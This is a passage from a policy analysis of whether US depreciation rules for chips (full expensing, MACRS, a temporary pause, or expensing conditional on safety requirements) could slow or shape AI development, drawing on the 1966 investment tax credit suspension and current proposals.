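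Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that such a tax would slow automation but thinks it would make society poorer. The tax would raise costs in the many fields that use computing, including drug discovery, medical imaging and weather forecasting. Albrecht also suggests that each company's spending on computing may benefit others, because manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply and users find new applications. If so, the market may provide too little computing, which would justify a subsidy. Lautz and colleagues make the related point that the public usually receives most of the benefit from new technologies.

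Faivre and Cen argue the opposite. A company that builds a more powerful model keeps the profit, while others bear some of the risk of cyberattacks, severe misuse or loss of control. A corrective tax would charge the company for the expected harm to others, so that it builds only when the benefits justify both its own spending and that harm. The revenue could also pay for inspectors and technical staff to oversee AI. Supporters of slower growth can add that it would give the government and workers more time to adapt, and that some of these harms would be irreversible.

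Both sides rely on effects that are very hard to measure. Moving a one-gigawatt data center's chips from full expensing to MACRS costs their owner about $700 million in present value, which would be the right size for a corrective tax if the chips caused $700 million of expected harm to others. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a figure used here only for illustration, the chips would cause that $700 million of expected harm by raising its probability by about one in 140,000. An opponent could equally assume $700 million of uncounted medical and scientific benefits, which would justify a subsidy of the same size. Albrecht is right to be wary of arguments that depend so much on an assumed number, including arguments for a subsidy.

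Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax probably can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money, because less use leaves less to tax. They prefer to tax income from capital more effectively across the whole economy.

Refusing all deductions on chips would raise less money for retraining the more it slowed AI, so the two goals conflict. Four companies that buy $444 billion of eligible US equipment a year would pay about $93 billion in extra tax over the life of those purchases if they didn't cut back. At the Congressional Research Service's midpoint, purchases would fall by 13 percent and the extra revenue would be $81 billion. At Hartley and colleagues' estimate, purchases would fall by 39 percent and the extra revenue would be $57 billion.

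### The 1966 suspension and the effect of a temporary pause

The United States has previously suspended investment tax breaks to slow capital spending. In September 1966, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to suspend a 7 percent tax credit for equipment and accelerated depreciation for buildings. Machinery makers were running close to full capacity, and the government wanted to reduce inflation. Congress agreed, with the tax breaks due to return in January 1968.

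After six months, Johnson declared that the suspension had worked and asked Congress to end it early (*Special Message to the Congress Recommending Reinstatement of the Investment Tax Credit*, 1967). Orders for machinery had fallen by 7 percent since September. Companies planned to raise spending on plants and equipment by less than 4 percent in 1967, compared with 17 percent the year before. The Senate Finance Committee also credited the suspension with reducing orders.

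Both were judging their own policy, and tight credit in 1966 would have slowed investment anyway. The tax change was also larger than a return to MACRS would be for chips. Losing a 7 percent credit costs a company 7 cents per dollar spent, while losing full expensing costs 2.3 cents.

The suspension may have worked partly because it was temporary. A company that expects a tax break to return can save money by waiting, so a temporary loss has a much larger effect while it lasts. The next table applies the formula for temporary tax changes to chips, assuming that companies are certain full expensing will return after a year:

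| Treatment of chips bought during the change | Rise in user cost if the change is permanent | Rise in user cost during a one-year change |
|---|---:|---:|
| MACRS | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Equal deductions over 15 years | 9.9% | 28.6% |
| No deduction ever | 26.6% | 76.9% |

A one-year pause is therefore the only way depreciation rules could have a very large effect on chip purchases. But many of the postponed orders would arrive as soon as the pause ended, so it would delay computing without permanently reducing the amount. Some companies would buy chips even during the pause. The harshest one-year rule would raise the user cost to 65 percent of the purchase price. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 earned 81 percent of its price in its first year, after running costs, so it would still have been worth buying.

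Congress could probably reverse a pause, but not quickly. In March 1967, Johnson asked Congress to restore the tax breaks, and he signed the bill in June. An AI company can revise its spending plans several times while Congress debates one tax bill. Companies that heard a pause was coming could also rush to buy before it began.

Faivre and Cen emphasize that tax bills have a procedural advantage because Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other AI laws would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

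### Risky computing, ordinary computing and other countries

A depreciation schedule can't easily separate dangerous uses of chips from ordinary ones, because the same chips can serve both. Congress could put the most powerful chips in a slower tax class based on their technical specifications. But ordinary users of those chips would pay more too, and manufacturers could design chips to fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia did when the United States first restricted exports to China.

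The rule would also affect companies according to their profits rather than the risks they take. A profitable cloud company running an ordinary web service would lose the full value of the write-off, while a loss-making developer training a very capable model on its own chips might lose almost nothing.

A slower depreciation schedule for all chips would be easy to administer, since companies already report when they buy equipment and how much they deduct. Making the rule more precise would require more definitions and inspections. A license or safety requirement aimed directly at the risk would then probably be no harder to enforce, and it could prohibit an activity that a company would otherwise pay extra tax to continue.

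US depreciation rules also apply only to companies that pay US tax, so they would not slow a foreign developer using foreign chips. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks’ Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026) describes governments competing for data centers with faster depreciation and other incentives. An agreement to slow AI through depreciation would therefore require countries to give up a tool they now use to attract investment. Supporters of faster building can reasonably argue that if the United States slowed down alone, it might lose some influence over how others develop AI. A 3 percent change in chip costs would have only a small effect in either direction.

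### Making full expensing conditional

Congress could limit the write-off to companies that meet certain requirements, such as reporting large training runs or protecting models from theft. Those companies would deduct the cost of their chips immediately, and the rest would depreciate theirs under MACRS.

The benefit could pay for a substantial amount of compliance work at a large site. For a $10 billion project with the same mix of costs as the data center in the Tax Foundation's case study, full expensing is worth about $208 million more than MACRS. Because compliance costs are deductible, the company could spend about $263 million on them before tax and break even. Spread over five years at a 7 percent discount rate, that is $60 million a year, enough for 200 security staff at $300,000 each. Under Epoch AI's estimate of the cost mix, and if half of the other costs qualify, the break-even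 figure would be about $79 million a year.

Audits and reports would probably cost much less than that at a site of this size. Protection against the best state-backed hackers could cost more, especially if it delayed the opening, because leaving the chips idle for about four weeks would cancel the benefit of expensing them. A company whose costs exceeded the benefit could accept MACRS and ignore the requirements.

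Congress could put more pressure on companies by making the alternative worse than MACRS. Full expensing would be worth about $565 million on the same project if companies that failed the requirements had to deduct their chips over 15 years, and $1.4 billion if they could never deduct them. A profitable company would find it hard to refuse, but one with no taxable profit would still have much less reason to comply.

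The requirements would suit some safety measures better than others. A cloud company usually owns the chips and takes the deduction, so it can reasonably report its largest customers and secure its buildings and networks. It has less control over whether a customer tests a model properly. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a company could pass the test while hardly reducing the underlying risk. Detailed safety standards might also be kept out of a reconciliation bill, because Senate rules exclude any provision whose budget effect is merely incidental to its purpose.

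During the Second World War, companies could deduct the cost of new plants quickly only if government officials certified that the plants were necessary for defense. In one case that reached the Supreme Court, a maker of engine bearings expanded its factory in 1944, but the War Production Board certified only part of the cost. The company and the tax authorities were still in dispute more than a decade later. Companies also needed a second certificate on whether the government had reimbursed them, which the Senate Finance Committee heard had caused "the greatest difficulty". The system shows that an agency can decide which investments deserve a faster deduction, though the purpose of a wartime factory was easier to see than that of a rack of servers.

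A search found no proposal to make full expensing depend on the safety or security of AI models. The closest is the AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, which would attach conditions to all federal support for data centers and names bonus depreciation in a footnote. It would require monthly reporting, independent verification and repayment when companies break the rules. Its conditions concern energy, jobs, local approval and executive pay, not what AI models can do.

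Senator Warner's package ties a write-off to an environmental standard, but not to the package's safety requirement. That requirement is in a separate bill, which would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release, as King & Spalding explain. The minimum fine for refusing access would be $100,000 a day. At that rate, the fines would take more than five years to equal the $208 million that the $10 billion project would lose without full expensing.

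Other proposals link safety to different rewards. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). To qualify, companies would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish their findings. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* proposes helping very large AI sites with energy and permits if they meet security requirements. It argues that developers in a race may fall behind if they pay for strong security on their own.

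A research credit and faster permits both have advantages over conditional expensing. The credit grows with the amount of safety work a company does, while the benefit of full expensing grows with the number of chips it buys. Faster permits could be worth far more to a developer than a 2.3 percent saving on chips, and would also help developers that pay no tax. But they would also speed up construction, so they suit someone who wants safer data centers better than someone who wants fewer.

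### Who already treats write-offs as AI policy

Researchers and policymakers have already connected depreciation rules to AI. Brookings published *The tax code already has an AI policy* in November 2026, and Treasury officials had credited full expensing with an investment boom more than a year earlier. In *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies*, the AI Now Institute recommends that Congress end the 100 percent write-off for data center equipment. Warner put a version of this idea into a bill, and Wyden proposed it in a white paper and later in draft text.

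Wamhoff and colleagues treat depreciation as part of the competition between machines and workers. They compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns the same amount over ten years. The company can deduct the machine's full cost immediately but can deduct the wages only as it pays them. Their options for Congress include repealing full expensing for all companies and moving closer to economic depreciation.

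The comparison works only if the company borrows to buy the machine. If it pays cash, it deducts the $500,000 when it spends the money, as it does with wages. The economic depreciation they describe is closer to book depreciation, because companies would take the same deductions for tax as in their accounts. With a six-year book life, that would raise the user cost of chips by 4.7 percent. It would also give managers a tax reason to assume shorter lives. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Albrecht cites, identifies a bias that doesn't depend on borrowing: companies pay payroll taxes on workers but not on machines.

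Some people want to control the pace of AI with taxes but not through depreciation rules. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson calling a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". None of the AI proposals described here would set depreciation schedules according to how fast computing should grow. President Lyndon Johnson's 1966 suspension did something similar for the whole economy, but its target was inflation, and officials could tell from order books and prices when to end it. A government pacing AI would first have to decide what evidence would justify speeding up or slowing down.
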